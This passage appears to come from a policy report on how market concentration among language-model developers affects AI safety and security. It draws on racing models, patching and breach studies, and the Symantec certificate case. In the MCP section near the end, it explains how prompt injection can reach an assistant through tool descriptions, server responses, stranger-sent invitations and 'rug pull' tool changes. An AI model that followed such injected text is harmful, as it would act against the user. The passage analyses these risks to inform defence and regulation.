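A supplier that releases an insecure assistant too early mainly harms its own customers. Other economists and philosophers have studied races in which one competitor's carelessness could harm everyone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum called μ (mu), and then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works safely with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

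A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. With e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and with e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. The maximum μ shows how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, the probability of disaster is:

1 − μ/(e × n), or zero if μ is at least e × n

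More teams and more enmity between them both raise the risk of disaster. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But a team causes a disaster only if it wins, and each of n equal teams has a one in n chance of winning. With more rivals, a team's own recklessness is less likely to cause a disaster, so the team has less reason to be careful.

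Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, the three formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

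In this model, the risk of disaster rises when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it, and a leader that sees a rival close behind takes risks to stay ahead. Adding teams also raises the risk, with one exception. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams cut corners on safety and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the probability of disaster falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five.

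Competition can be fierce even among a few firms. Korinek and Vipra report that in November 2024, each of the four top-ranked developers had released or updated its best model within the previous three months. OpenAI had repeatedly released an update shortly after losing first place on the leaderboard. A count of firms would not measure this kind of rivalry, which e is meant to capture.

### Can a few rivals slow down together?

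Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models developers that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Each gains by arriving earlier, but a catastrophe caused by any of them ruins all of them. A developer accepts another month's delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard by at least:

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of developers, and r is the monthly discount rate, or how much waiting a month reduces the value of future earnings. κ (kappa) measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning the market, and π is the share of the industry's total value that goes to the winner. In Gan's main example, this threshold is 5.0 percent with two developers, 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four. If a common rule slowed all developers equally, none would fall behind, and the threshold would be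 r, or 0.25 percent.

The probability of catastrophe in this example is 53 percent with two developers, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. These figures aren't forecasts; Gan took the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set κ so that three developers would spend half their computing power on capability research. The ranking also depends partly on the assumption that adding a developer doesn't by itself add danger. If each developer does add its own fixed amount of danger, individual developers may slow down as their number grows, though total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

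*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result. In its model, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms leads them to put more of it into speed and less into safety. Here too, consolidation improves welfare only in some circumstances.

Even a small group may need somebody to enforce restraint. In Gan's model of three developers, when one slows to the pace that would be best for all, the other two cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. This achieves 27 percent of the risk reduction that a common rule would. If every developer must raise safety's share of computing power from 5 to 25 percent, risk falls from 75 to 54 percent, but capability research rises to 75 percent of computing power because each developer can race more safely. Gan therefore expects little effect on speed from the voluntary accord that six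 AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026, which covers safety controls and audits but sets no limit on pace.

The race could also end without consolidation. If every developer published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and Gan calculates that they would slow to the same pace as under a common rule. Real companies publish late and keep some of their research private, so this case is mainly useful as a benchmark.

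Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more optimistic about voluntary restraint. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. The firms race when this danger is low, but when it is high, the leader has good reason to pause and let safety research catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible, so two markets with the same number of firms and the same technology could behave differently.

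Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a hidden lead before its rival responds. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowledge increases danger, but their teams choose a safety level only once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can keep reacting to each other. The newer model is probably a better guide to companies that release products every few months, but it includes only two firms, so it can't show what happens when a third joins.

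The gap between competitors may matter as much as their number. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A market with one leader and two followers far behind might therefore be less safe than one with five equal competitors. The result is only suggestive, because participants in an experiment, unlike companies, don't have customers or lawyers.

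Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that a first-mover advantage can lead to premature release, especially when the firms' technologies are similar. But a firm can also wait and learn from its rivals' mistakes at no cost, so some firms may prefer not to be first. In that case, too few firms enter.

These models apply better to catastrophic risks than to smaller failures, such as a connector that leaks data from a law firm's assistant. If a connector exposes one supplier's customers, that supplier's rivals may benefit, so the suppliers have no shared disaster to avoid and lose most of their reasons for mutual restraint. They still face pressure to release quickly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a company that delays a release for extra testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

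### Supervising a few large firms

Gan's common rule needs a regulator that can enforce it on every developer, which should be easier with four developers than with forty. Some of the work of supervision is the same for every firm, since inspectors have to learn its systems and get to know its staff. If, to use invented numbers, each developer requires ten inspectors and every hundred connectors require one more, forty developers with 10,000 connectors between them would need 500 inspectors, while four developers with the same number of connectors would need 140.

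But if those four platforms grow until they have 50,000 connectors, the regulator needs 540 inspectors, more than it started with. Consolidation reduces the number of inspectors needed for the things developers control themselves. The reduction is much smaller for the parts that thousands of other companies supply, unless the regulator can make the platforms responsible for checking them.

A regulator that oversees four firms can also judge each one individually. A rule for forty firms has to suit a typical firm, so it will be too strict for some and too lax for others. Individual treatment fits better, but it turns rule-making into negotiation, and outsiders may not be able to tell a sensible exception from a favour.

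Negotiation favours whoever knows more, and a regulator rarely knows what a security measure costs. If one supplier out of ten complains that isolating customers' data would cost $50 million and the other nine have done it for $5 million each, the regulator can ignore the complaint. If there are only two suppliers, both may exaggerate. A dominant platform also sees more attacks than anyone else and can decide how much to reveal about them. Mandatory incident reports and independent testing would give the regulator more of this information, though someone has to choose and pay the testers.

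Anderson shows how testing can go wrong when vendors pay for it. Under the Orange Book, an older American scheme, the government evaluated products it would rely on itself. Under its international successor, the Common Criteria, vendors pay commercial evaluators and so look for the one who will ask the fewest questions. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed evaluations and found none of them satisfactory. Consolidation could make this worse by making evaluators more dependent on each client. An evaluator with fifty equal clients loses 2 percent of its income if one leaves after a bad report, while an evaluator with three loses a third. If the regulator assigned evaluators and paid them from a levy on the industry, much of this pressure would disappear.

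The bargaining power of a regulator and a firm depends on what happens if they can't agree. The regulator's ultimate threat is to suspend the firm's product. Suspending a supplier with 1 percent of the market would inconvenience a few customers, but suspending one with 40 percent, Anthropic's share of US enterprise spending in the Menlo estimate, could disrupt much of the economy. The larger firm can reasonably expect the regulator to back down. It could also threaten to leave the market. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard raises investment in safety, but a very strict one reduces profits and may drive the provider out. The exit of a sole provider would leave its customers with no replacement.

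Penalties short of a shutdown can be easier to enforce against a large company, because it has a valuable reputation and enough money to pay a fine, and it can't easily close down and reopen under another name. Consolidation therefore probably makes it easier to enforce repairs and reporting deadlines, but harder to enforce a shutdown.

It also matters whether firms merge within a layer of the market or across layers. If different companies supply chips, cloud computing and models, a regulator can turn to a developer's cloud supplier when the developer ignores its orders. The regulator has fewer such options when a developer owns its data centres and designs its own chips. One dominant firm in each layer might therefore be easier to govern than three rivals that each own every layer.

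An industry with fewer firms may also find it easier to influence its regulator. Suppose a weaker rule would save the industry $100 million a year, and a lobbying campaign to get it would cost $5 million. If there are four equal firms, each would save $25 million, so any one of them has reason to pay for the whole campaign. If there are a hundred, each would save only $1 million and would rather let the others pay. Small groups therefore often organise more effectively than large ones, such as the millions of users who would each lose a little from the weaker rule.

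Capture can produce strict rules as well as weak ones, because large firms may welcome requirements that smaller rivals can't afford. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention to slow AI could mainly protect established firms and their profits. A strict security standard is therefore not enough to show that a regulator is independent. Better evidence would be that the standard imposed real costs on the largest firms, or that the regulator adopted it against their wishes.

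The large firms may also disagree. A developer whose connectors are already secure gains from a rule that its rivals can't yet meet, and it has a strong incentive to tell the regulator about their failures. Rivalry would then make the regulator better informed and harder to capture. This protection is weakest when the firms work together, and the fewer firms there are, the more easily they can agree on prices as well as on security. US guidance, as Gan describes it, calls for weighing the benefits of qualifying joint work on standards against the harm to competition, rather than banning such work outright.

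Korinek and Vipra worry that if AI systems could eventually do any mental work that people do, the companies controlling them might gain political and social power on a scale that no regulator has faced. This is speculative, but it would shift the balance against concentration, because the savings from having fewer firms to inspect would be small by comparison.

The table shows what each argument implies for the five questions about governing if the number of developers falls but at least two remain.

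| Question | Competing on security | Hidden security and early release | Racing | Supervision and bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much use does a rule reach? | No prediction | Less than market shares suggest, if outside software has broad access | No prediction, but a rule that misses one competitor loses much of its effect | Most use of models, but not necessarily the connectors |
| Do firms follow the same requirements? | Similar firms choose similar security levels, even without a standard | On paper, but certificates mean little if vendors choose their evaluators | Rarely by choice, unless they fear a shared disaster | Agreement is easier, and so is shaping the rules to suit the firms |
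| Do products change more slowly than rules? | No prediction | Only once the contest for the market is over | Usually somewhat slower, but close rivals may still hurry | Only if the regulator can delay releases |
| Do security outcomes improve? | Yes, if few users are locked in | Not much, unless buyers can compare products or suppliers pay for losses | Catastrophic risk usually falls; no clear prediction for ordinary flaws | Yes, if the regulator stays independent and well informed |
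| Can an authority make a firm change course? | No prediction | More easily if the firm is liable for damage | More easily if every competitor must do the same | More easily for repairs and fines, less easily for a shutdown |

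## Evidence from browsers, operating systems and other software markets

Older software markets have decades of records that can be used to test these predictions. Most of the statistical work measures how long a company takes to release a patch (a repair to software that customers already have) after it learns of a security flaw. Patch times leave out flaws that nobody reports, and a patch protects only the customers who install it. But they indicate how hard a company tries once it knows its product is unsafe.

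### Vendors that share a flaw

Products from different companies often contain the same borrowed code, so one flaw can affect several vendors at once. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, used this to measure competition by comparing how quickly patches arrived for flaws that affected few vendors and flaws that affected many. Their data cover a wide range of software from 2000 to 2003, according to Jo.

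Arora and colleagues found evidence of two kinds of pressure on software companies to fix flaws quickly. The first comes from competition. If two companies sell mail servers with the same flaw, customers can see which company repairs it first and hold the delay against the other. The second comes from attackers. If a printer maker uses the same faulty code and releases a patch, attackers can study the patch, work out the flaw and use it against the mail servers. The mail-server companies then have to hurry even though they don't compete with the printer maker.

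*Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (2005), an early version of the study, found that competition from sellers of similar products brought patches forward by 52 days on average, and that the risk of another vendor's patch revealing the flaw brought them forward by 24 days.

Vendors with 10 percent higher sales of a product also patched it about 2.5 days sooner. If that relation holds for larger differences, doubling sales would speed up patches by about 18 days. If two equal companies with no other rivals merged, their patches would then arrive 18 days sooner because of size but 52 days later because competition had ended. This is rough arithmetic on averages, but it suggests that a larger security budget may not make up for losing the last competitor.

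One weakness of this comparison is that a flaw in widely shared code probably attracts more attention from researchers and journalists, which could speed up patches even if the vendors ignored one another.

### Browser patches

Jo found the opposite pattern among web browsers. The working paper covers 586 flaws found between 2007 and 2016, three-quarters of them in Microsoft's Internet Explorer. Three programmes that look for flaws or pay outsiders to find them reported these to the browser makers and recorded the dates. Patches took 100 days on average and 302 at most.

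With one fewer firm in the market, a browser maker released its patch about five days sooner. The margin of error is wide, from less than one day to about ten. When concentration was measured with the concentration index instead, a rise of 1,000 points was associated with patches 9 to 11 days sooner, depending on the statistical method.

All of this happened in a concentrated market. Between four and eight firms had more than 0.5 percent of users at any time, and the index ranged from 2,460 to 5,750, always above the US threshold of 1,800. Menlo's estimate for US enterprise spending on language models (2,770 to 2,914) falls within the same range, so the data are more relevant to the present language-model market than to a market with thirty suppliers that shrinks to eight, which they don't cover.

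The result changes for a browser maker with at least 40 percent of the market. Jo describes the benefit of concentration as weaker for such a firm, but the working paper's estimates imply that the benefit reverses. The table converts these estimates into days, starting from a smaller browser maker that needs 100 days in a market of seven firms.

| Firms in the market | Days to patch, firm below 40 percent | Days to patch, firm at 40 percent or more |
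|---|---|---|
| 7 | 100 | 96 |
| 6 | 93 | 116 |
| 5 | 87 | 140 |
| 4 | 81 | 169 |

As rivals disappear, smaller firms patch faster while the dominant firm patches more slowly. This roughly fits Jo's equation if dominant firms have many locked-in users. The right-hand column is less reliable than the left because only about 76 of the 586 flaws belonged to a dominant firm, and a simpler statistical method gives a reversal too small to distinguish from chance. In the published version, which uses data from 2009 to 2018, Jo again reports faster patching in more concentrated markets and a weaker effect for a very dominant vendor. If the pattern carried over to language models, Anthropic's estimated 40 percent of US enterprise spending would put it at the threshold.

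Other factors affected patch times more than the number of rivals did. Patches arrived about 1.5 days sooner each quarter, or almost two months sooner over the decade. Firefox patches came 24 to 26 days sooner than Internet Explorer's. Browsers with an open-source rendering engine, the part that turns code into a visible page, were patched about 18 to 22 days sooner than the rest. A government that wanted faster browser patches would have done better to focus on factors other than the number of firms.

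### How both results can be true

Arora and colleagues studied many products, only some of whose makers had a direct rival with the same flaw, while Jo studied one market that always had at least four firms. In Jo's equation, security rises steeply when a monopolist gets its first competitor, then falls slowly as more arrive. Arora and colleagues may have measured mostly the steep rise, and Jo mostly the slow fall.

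Customers could also judge the vendors more easily in the first study. When two products have the same flaw, customers can compare the patch dates. Browsers mostly have separate flaws, and few users know how long any of them stayed open. Some of the 52 days may therefore come from easy comparison, which does not depend on the number of suppliers. An independent laboratory could create the same pressure by trying the same prompt injection on every major assistant and publishing the date on which each supplier stopped it.

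Vendors also release patches sooner when someone makes the flaw public, according to *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010). An earlier version, *An Empirical Analysis of Vendor Response to Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2005), estimated that immediate disclosure brings patches forward by almost 29 days. In Jo's data, flaws that became public on schedule got their patches 49 days sooner. That figure probably exaggerates the effect of disclosure, because the programmes usually published a flaw once a patch existed, so a fast patch could itself lead to an on-time disclosure.

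Disclosure deadlines don't depend on market structure. Google's Project Zero, for example, gives companies 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing it, whatever their market share. Microsoft took about four months to repair EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot, which is somewhat longer than the average for browser flaws. One case isn't enough to show that assistants take longer to repair, but this repair would have missed a 90-day deadline.

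### Hospitals and data breaches

The number of break-ins would be a better measure of security than patching speed, because a company can patch quickly and still expose its customers to attack. American hospitals are useful for studying how market concentration affects break-ins, because they must report data breaches to the government and many of them have merged.

Gaynor, Hydari and Telang (2012), in *Is Patient Data Better Protected in Competitive Healthcare Markets?*, matched about 200 hospital breaches between 2006 and 2011 with hospital concentration in 380 urban areas. A 100-point higher Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of concentration, was associated with 5 percent fewer breaches. Going from five equal hospitals to four raises the index by 500 points, which would mean about a quarter fewer breaches. They argue that patients can see a new ward or a famous teaching programme but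 can't see data security, so hospitals facing strong competition spend their money on what patients notice. Consistent with this, they found that hospitals in competitive areas were more likely to have residency programmes and links to medical schools.

A simpler explanation may be that an area with ten small hospitals has more organisations that can lose data and report it than an area with one large hospital. Gaynor and colleagues adjusted for the number of beds and people in each area but not for the number of hospitals. When they compared individual hospitals instead, the effect of concentration was no longer distinguishable from chance once they took other differences into account. Another of their results also looks too strong, because it implies that going from five equal hospitals to four would cut the number of exposed records by about 72 percent.

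Mergers themselves seem to increase the risk of data breaches. Clement (2023), in *M&A Effect on Data Breaches in Hospitals*, studied deals from 2010 to 2022 and compared hospitals that were merging with hospitals that would merge at least two years later. This kept hospitals that never attracted a buyer out of the comparison group. In the two years around the closing date, the probability of a breach was 6 percent, against 3 percent in the comparison group. Most of the difference came from hacking, which rose from 0.5 to 2.6 percent. Breaches caused by employees also rose, but not by enough to rule out chance.

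Much of the increase in hacking came before the deal closed and the hospitals began connecting their computers. The probability of a hack in that year was 1.4 percent, ten times that of the comparison group. Clement thinks criminals learn from news of a merger which hospitals have money for a ransom. Buyers also inspect a hospital's computers before they sign, so some of the early breaches may be older break-ins that the inspection uncovered. After closing, joining two incompatible systems creates more openings for hackers.

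The American Hospital Association, the hospitals' own trade body, argues in *Mergers help health systems keep patient data secure* (2019) that larger systems often have more money, experts and technology for cybersecurity. This could be true in the long run even if the merger years are dangerous. Clement also found smaller increases in deals involving publicly traded hospitals, which may have better internal controls.

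These studies concern concentration among hospitals, which buy software. Marti (2024), in *Competition and Cybercrime*, studied the companies that supply hospitals with electronic records systems, a closer parallel to language-model platforms. When the share of a vendor's other hospital customers with a criminal breach rose by one percentage point, a hospital's own risk of such a breach in the same year rose by about 12 percent. Marti found no clear effect of this kind for mistakes such as lost papers, or among hospitals that shared only a state or a purchasing group. This fits the idea that criminals who find a way into one vendor's product use it against many of its customers.

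Marti's main comparison doesn't show that a vendor's size causes many of its customers to have breaches in the same year. A small vendor with a badly made product would have the same pattern, and the comparison doesn't adjust for lasting differences in quality between vendors. An attempt to correct for this produced very unstable estimates, including one in which risk was multiplied by more than 4,000.

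Hospitals' responses to breaches may be more informative. They bought additional security tools but did not switch records vendors, and Marti found little sign that they had considered security when they chose a vendor. Most followed their purchasing group or the local market leader, or kept the system they had. In Jo's equation, nearly all of these hospitals count as locked-in customers.

### Microsoft's security overhaul

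In 1999 a federal judge found that Microsoft's share of operating systems for ordinary personal computers had been above 90 percent every year for a decade. During those years its products became known for new features and weak security. This suggests that a concentrated and mature market is not enough to produce good security standards.

In July 2001, a self-copying program called Code Red infected about 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours. It used a flaw in Microsoft's web-server software for which Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier. Another such program, Nimda, followed in September, and the research firm Gartner advised companies hit by both to start looking immediately for an alternative to Microsoft's web server. The free program Apache was available and already ran more than half of all websites, but most desktop customers had no practical alternative to Microsoft's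 software.

In January 2002, Bill Gates wrote to all Microsoft employees that security must come before new features whenever the two conflicted. The following month, the company stopped work on new Windows features and had about 8,500 people take security training and search existing code for flaws. Microsoft had planned for the work to take one month, but it took about two, and the company estimated the cost at $100 million.

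Changes to the products followed more slowly. Windows Server 2003 came with its web server off by default, which removed one of the main routes that Code Red had used. In October 2003 Microsoft began releasing patches on a fixed day each month. A large update to Windows XP in August 2004 turned on a firewall by default, and that year Microsoft made a set of security steps compulsory for most of its new products. By Microsoft's own count, Windows Server 2003 needed about 60 percent fewer serious security bulletins in its first year than Windows 2000 had.

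The attacks continued in the meantime. The Slammer worm spread in January 2003 through a flaw that Microsoft had patched six months before, and Blaster spread that August through one it had patched less than a month before. The problem of unpatched computers persisted. In May 2017, the WannaCry attack disrupted English hospitals and many companies around the world two months after Microsoft had released the patch. Windows then ran on 87 percent of desktop computers, as Jo notes. Hosted assistants avoid this problem because providers can fix flaws without users installing a patch, as the EchoLeak repair showed.

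The first part of this history counts against the maturity view. Microsoft had been dominant for about ten years before it began the overhaul, and it did so only after damaging attacks and in a year when some of its customers had a real alternative. The years after 2002 fit the view better, because Microsoft's security rules became clearer, its patches became regular, and its main product changed more slowly. Windows Vista reached consumers in January 2007, more than five years after its predecessor, XP, partly because Microsoft had moved engineers to the 2004 security update.

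Microsoft's dominance also helped once it had decided to act, since one change of default settings reached hundreds of millions of computers. A few years later, Computerwoche's *Microsoft earns patching praise from IT execs* reported that corporate technology managers approved of its patching, and contrasted its schedule with those of Cisco and Sun, which released patches whenever they were ready. Cisco was also dominant, as the leading maker of internet routers, but it responded to an embarrassing flaw in them very differently. It had recently gone to court to stop a researcher from discussing the flaw, and had conference organisers tear more than 30 pages out of the printed proceedings.

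### Browser makers and website certificates

Microsoft largely decided for itself what to change. In the market for website certificates, a few companies forced security rules on others.

A certificate is a small file that proves a website's identity. When someone visits a site, the browser checks that a company it trusts, called a certificate authority, has signed the site's certificate. If the browser doesn't trust the signer, it shows a full-page warning and most visitors leave. Each large browser maker keeps or relies on a list of trusted authorities, and an authority dropped from the main lists can no longer sell certificates that most browsers accept.

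Symantec was one of the largest certificate authorities, and in early 2015 its brands accounted for more than 30 percent of valid certificates. That September, Google found a certificate for google.com in a public certificate log. Symantec staff had created it as a test, without Google's permission. Google then required Symantec to record all new certificates in such logs from June 2016.

In January 2017 an independent researcher searching the logs found more certificates that Symantec should not have issued. The company had let outside partners check applicants' identities without properly supervising them. In March, Google's engineers proposed gradually withdrawing trust in Symantec's certificates and said the problem affected at least 30,000 of them. Symantec put the number at 127 and called Google's statements exaggerated.

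After four months of argument, Google settled on a timetable. Symantec had to have another company issue its certificates by December 2017. Chrome would reject Symantec's older certificates from April 2018 and the rest from October 2018. In August 2017, Symantec agreed to sell its certificate business to DigiCert, a competitor, for about $950 million and a stake in that company.

Google's threat was credible because Chrome had 53 percent of the browser market in 2017, according to figures Jo cites. Website owners could not tell half of their visitors to use another browser. Concentration among browser makers therefore allowed Google to discipline a large firm in the neighbouring market.

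Browser makers still gave Symantec more time because of its size. In 2011, the main browsers took only days to stop trusting DigiNotar, a small Dutch authority whose systems intruders had used to make false certificates. DigiNotar went bankrupt within weeks. Its removal caused some disruption, since its customers included parts of the Dutch government, but it affected far fewer websites than Symantec's. With Symantec, 19 months passed between Google's proposal and the final step in Chrome. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, postponed its last step from October to December 2018 because more than 1 percent of the million most popular websites had not replaced their Symantec certificates.

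Shorter certificate lifetimes reduce this problem. If an authority issues a false certificate, or a thief steals the secret key that goes with a real one, the harm usually ends when the certificate expires. Short lifetimes also push website owners to automate replacement, so that they can change authorities quickly. The maximum has fallen repeatedly since browser makers and authorities agreed on their first common rules:

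| In force from | Longest permitted lifetime |
|---|---|
| July 2012 | 60 months |
| April 2015 | 39 months |
| March 2018 | 825 days |
| September 2020 | 398 days |
| March 2026 | 200 days |
| March 2027 | 100 days |
| March 2029 | 47 days |

The two groups vote on these rules in the CA/Browser Forum, and a proposal needs the support of both. In 2019 the browser makers voted for a limit of 398 days, but the proposal failed because most of the authorities voted against it. In February 2020 Apple announced that its Safari browser would reject certificates issued from September onward if they had longer lifetimes. Google and Mozilla adopted the same limit, and the forum changed its rules to match.

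Apple also proposed the 47-day limit. When the forum voted in April 2025, all four participating browser makers and 25 authorities supported it, five authorities abstained and nobody opposed it. By then the authorities knew that a browser maker could impose a limit without their agreement.

These dates suggest that a mature, concentrated market can change quickly. Website certificates date from the 1990s and a handful of browser makers control access to the market, yet the main rule will have become stricter six times in seventeen years. The changes were predictable, though. The 2025 vote gave website owners almost four years' notice of the final limit, and the first reduction took effect eleven months after the vote. Predictability may be what customers and regulators need most, because it lets them prepare for a new rule before it applies.

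### What language-model platforms share with these markets

Three conditions helped browser makers enforce security rules on certificate authorities. Compliance was easy to check, the penalty was credible, and most of the companies enforcing the rules did not sell certificates themselves. Language-model platforms only partly meet these conditions.

Anyone can read a certificate's lifetime from the certificate itself. Some rules for AI assistants could be nearly as easy to check. An inspector could check whether a law firm's assistant can send email without approval, which folders it can open, and whether its access credentials expire after a day or a year. Resistance to prompt injection is much harder to check, because a tester can try a thousand known attacks and still miss the one an attacker uses next.

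The penalty against Symantec was credible partly because a website owner can replace one valid certificate with another without visitors noticing. A law firm that changes its AI assistant has much more to redo, and the new model might do some of the work worse. But OpenAI's loss of its early lead suggests that model customers can switch suppliers more easily than hospitals or the desktop users of 2001 could, so a supplier with a reputation for leaks could lose a lot of business. Microsoft faced a similar threat in web servers just before its security overhaul.

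Frontier developers have no obvious equivalent of the browser makers. The large cloud companies come closest, because many businesses reach models through them and they could refuse to host a model that failed a security test. But Google trains its own models, and Microsoft and Amazon have invested heavily in developers whose models they sell. Browser makers were not fully independent of certificate authorities either. Google set up its own certificate authority in 2017, the year it acted against Symantec, though certificates are a tiny part of its business and models are becoming a central part.

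Connectors and other add-ons are a better match for the browser case, because the platform stands between the connector's maker and the customer, much as the browser stands between a certificate authority and a website's visitors. The platform can refuse a connector that asks for access to a whole mailbox but needs only the calendar, and customers can often find another connector that does the same job. A few large platforms could impose such a rule on thousands of small suppliers faster than a legislature could, as Apple did when it limited certificate lifetimes to 398 days.

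As Anderson's account of older platforms suggests, language-model platforms may put off security rules for connectors while they still need outside programmers, or use the rules to shut out rival connectors. Public records would make both problems easier to spot. Outsiders could catch Symantec issuing improper certificates because the certificates appeared in logs that anyone could search. They could monitor connectors in the same way if platforms published each connector's permissions and any later changes.

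## How fast language-model platforms and their connections change

New language models arrive every few weeks, and customers of language-model platforms seldom get more than six months to prepare for a model's retirement. By comparison, website owners had almost four years to prepare for the final limit on certificate lifetimes.

According to its *Changelog*, OpenAI released seven flagship models between August 2025 and October 2026 (GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.4, 5.5, 5.6 and GPT-6 Astra), or about one every nine weeks. The shortest gap, between 5.1 and 5.2, was four weeks. The dates in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* imply nine releases over the same fifteen months, counting both top lines, Opus and Fable. Google released three top models (Gemini 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 4 Argon). It also released four versions of its cheaper Flash model between May and September 2026, and advertised the first of them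 for frontier-level coding and agent work.

These counts leave out changes that developers make under an existing name. Programmers can request the model name "chat-latest" from OpenAI and get whichever model ChatGPT is using at that moment. The name pointed to five different versions between May and October 2026. OpenAI recommends its numbered models instead for business products.

### Retirements

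A company that hosts its models can also withdraw them. Requests to the old model then fail, or go to a newer one.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. It gave six months' notice for GPT-5 but only three for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, without explaining why. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice. It gave about six months for Claude Opus 3 in 2025, but has given 60 to 62 days for every retirement it has scheduled since December 2025.

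Google has been the least predictable of the three. In late 2025, Google's *Gemini deprecations* listed earliest shutdown dates for its stable models about a year after their release. The stable Gemini 3.7 Flash lasted eight weeks. In September 2026, Google told customers that its 2.5 models were not deprecated and would stay available until further notice. Less than seven weeks later it deprecated 2.5 Pro, and on 1 December it began sending requests for 2.5 Pro to a different model, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements.

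The table includes announced end dates that are still in the future. It also includes Windows 10 as an example of a mature product.

| Product | Time in service | Notice before the end |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21 months | 3 months |
| GPT-5 | 16 months | 6 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14 months | 2 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 12 months | 2 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 months | 29 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | under 4 months | 11 days |
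| Gemini 4 Argon | 9 weeks | 14 days |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 8 weeks | none |
| Windows 10 | 10 years | 10 years |

Language models offer less continuity than Windows 10 did. Microsoft published the end date for Windows 10 when it launched the product in 2015. Most programs written for the first version still ran on the last, even though Microsoft released a large update about twice a year for much of that decade. By contrast, Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list five ways software written for Claude Sonnet 5 can break on Sonnet 5.5, which came out three months later.

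Other replacements are much less disruptive. Google is replacing Gemini 4 Argon with a model that accepts the same requests at the same price, so Argon's short life makes the change look more disruptive than it is.

Quick retirement clearly helps security in one way, because customers can't keep running an outdated hosted model after its developer switches it off. But it also makes security tests go out of date. Suppose the law firm spent September 2026 testing Gemini 3.7 Flash with hostile emails. From 8 October, Google answered the firm's requests with 3.8 Flash, even if the firm changed nothing. The new model might resist those emails better or worse, and the firm would have to repeat the tests to find out. A regulator that needed six months to evaluate a model would have finished evaluating 3.7 Flash about four months after Google replaced it.

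The tools around the models change just as quickly. OpenAI launched Agent Builder, a visual tool for designing agents, in October 2025. Eight months later, it announced that the tool would shut down on 30 November 2026. In September 2026, Google released a new version of its Antigravity agent that changed the names and inputs of the tools for reading and changing files. Customers whose safety checks looked for the old tool names had 18 days to rewrite them before the old version shut down.

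### What passes through a connector

Connectors have their own release history, much of which is the history of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the convention that Anthropic introduced. Model Context Protocol (2025) describes three parts. The host is the application the customer uses, such as the law firm's assistant. The host runs one or more clients, each of which handles the connection to one server. A server is a program that gives access to a service such as a calendar or a document store, and it may run on the user's computer or on another company's machines.

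Suppose a lawyer asks the assistant when Tuesday's meeting starts.

1. The client requests a list of the calendar server's tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description and the inputs it accepts. The client has no way to confirm that a tool does what its description says.
2. The host gives the model the lawyer's question together with these descriptions. Because the model reads both as text, a dishonest server can put a prompt injection in a description.
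3. The model writes a request to search the calendar for Tuesday. It doesn't contact the server itself. The host decides whether to pass the request on, perhaps after asking the lawyer, and has to judge whether the model is doing what the lawyer wanted or following somebody else's text.
4. The client sends the request to the server along with an access token, a string of characters that works as a temporary key. The server has to trust that the client is acting for the lawyer. The client has to trust the server with the contents of the request.
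5. The server returns the meeting, and the host adds it to the text the model is reading. If a stranger sent the invitation, the stranger's words have now reached the model, which may go on to request another tool.

A server can change what its tools do after the user has approved them. *Exposed by Design* (2026) notes that researchers call this a rug pull. Servers can also label their tools as read-only or destructive, which helps a host decide when to ask for permission. But the server supplies these labels itself, so they protect better against accidents than against a dishonest server.

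### Which security rules came late

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 without a framework for authorisation, the process of deciding who may access what. This posed less of a risk at first because many early servers ran on the user's own computer, where the operating system already controlled access. The gap mattered more once assistants began connecting to servers across the internet.

| Date | Adoption | New security rules |
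|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Anthropic releases MCP | None for authorisation |
| March 2025 | | A standard way to grant access |
| May 2025 | OpenAI's programming interface supports remote servers | |
| June 2025 | | Clients must request tokens for a named server |
| August 2025 | OpenAI adds its own connectors for Google apps, Dropbox and others | |
| November 2025 | | Users can grant access in stages |
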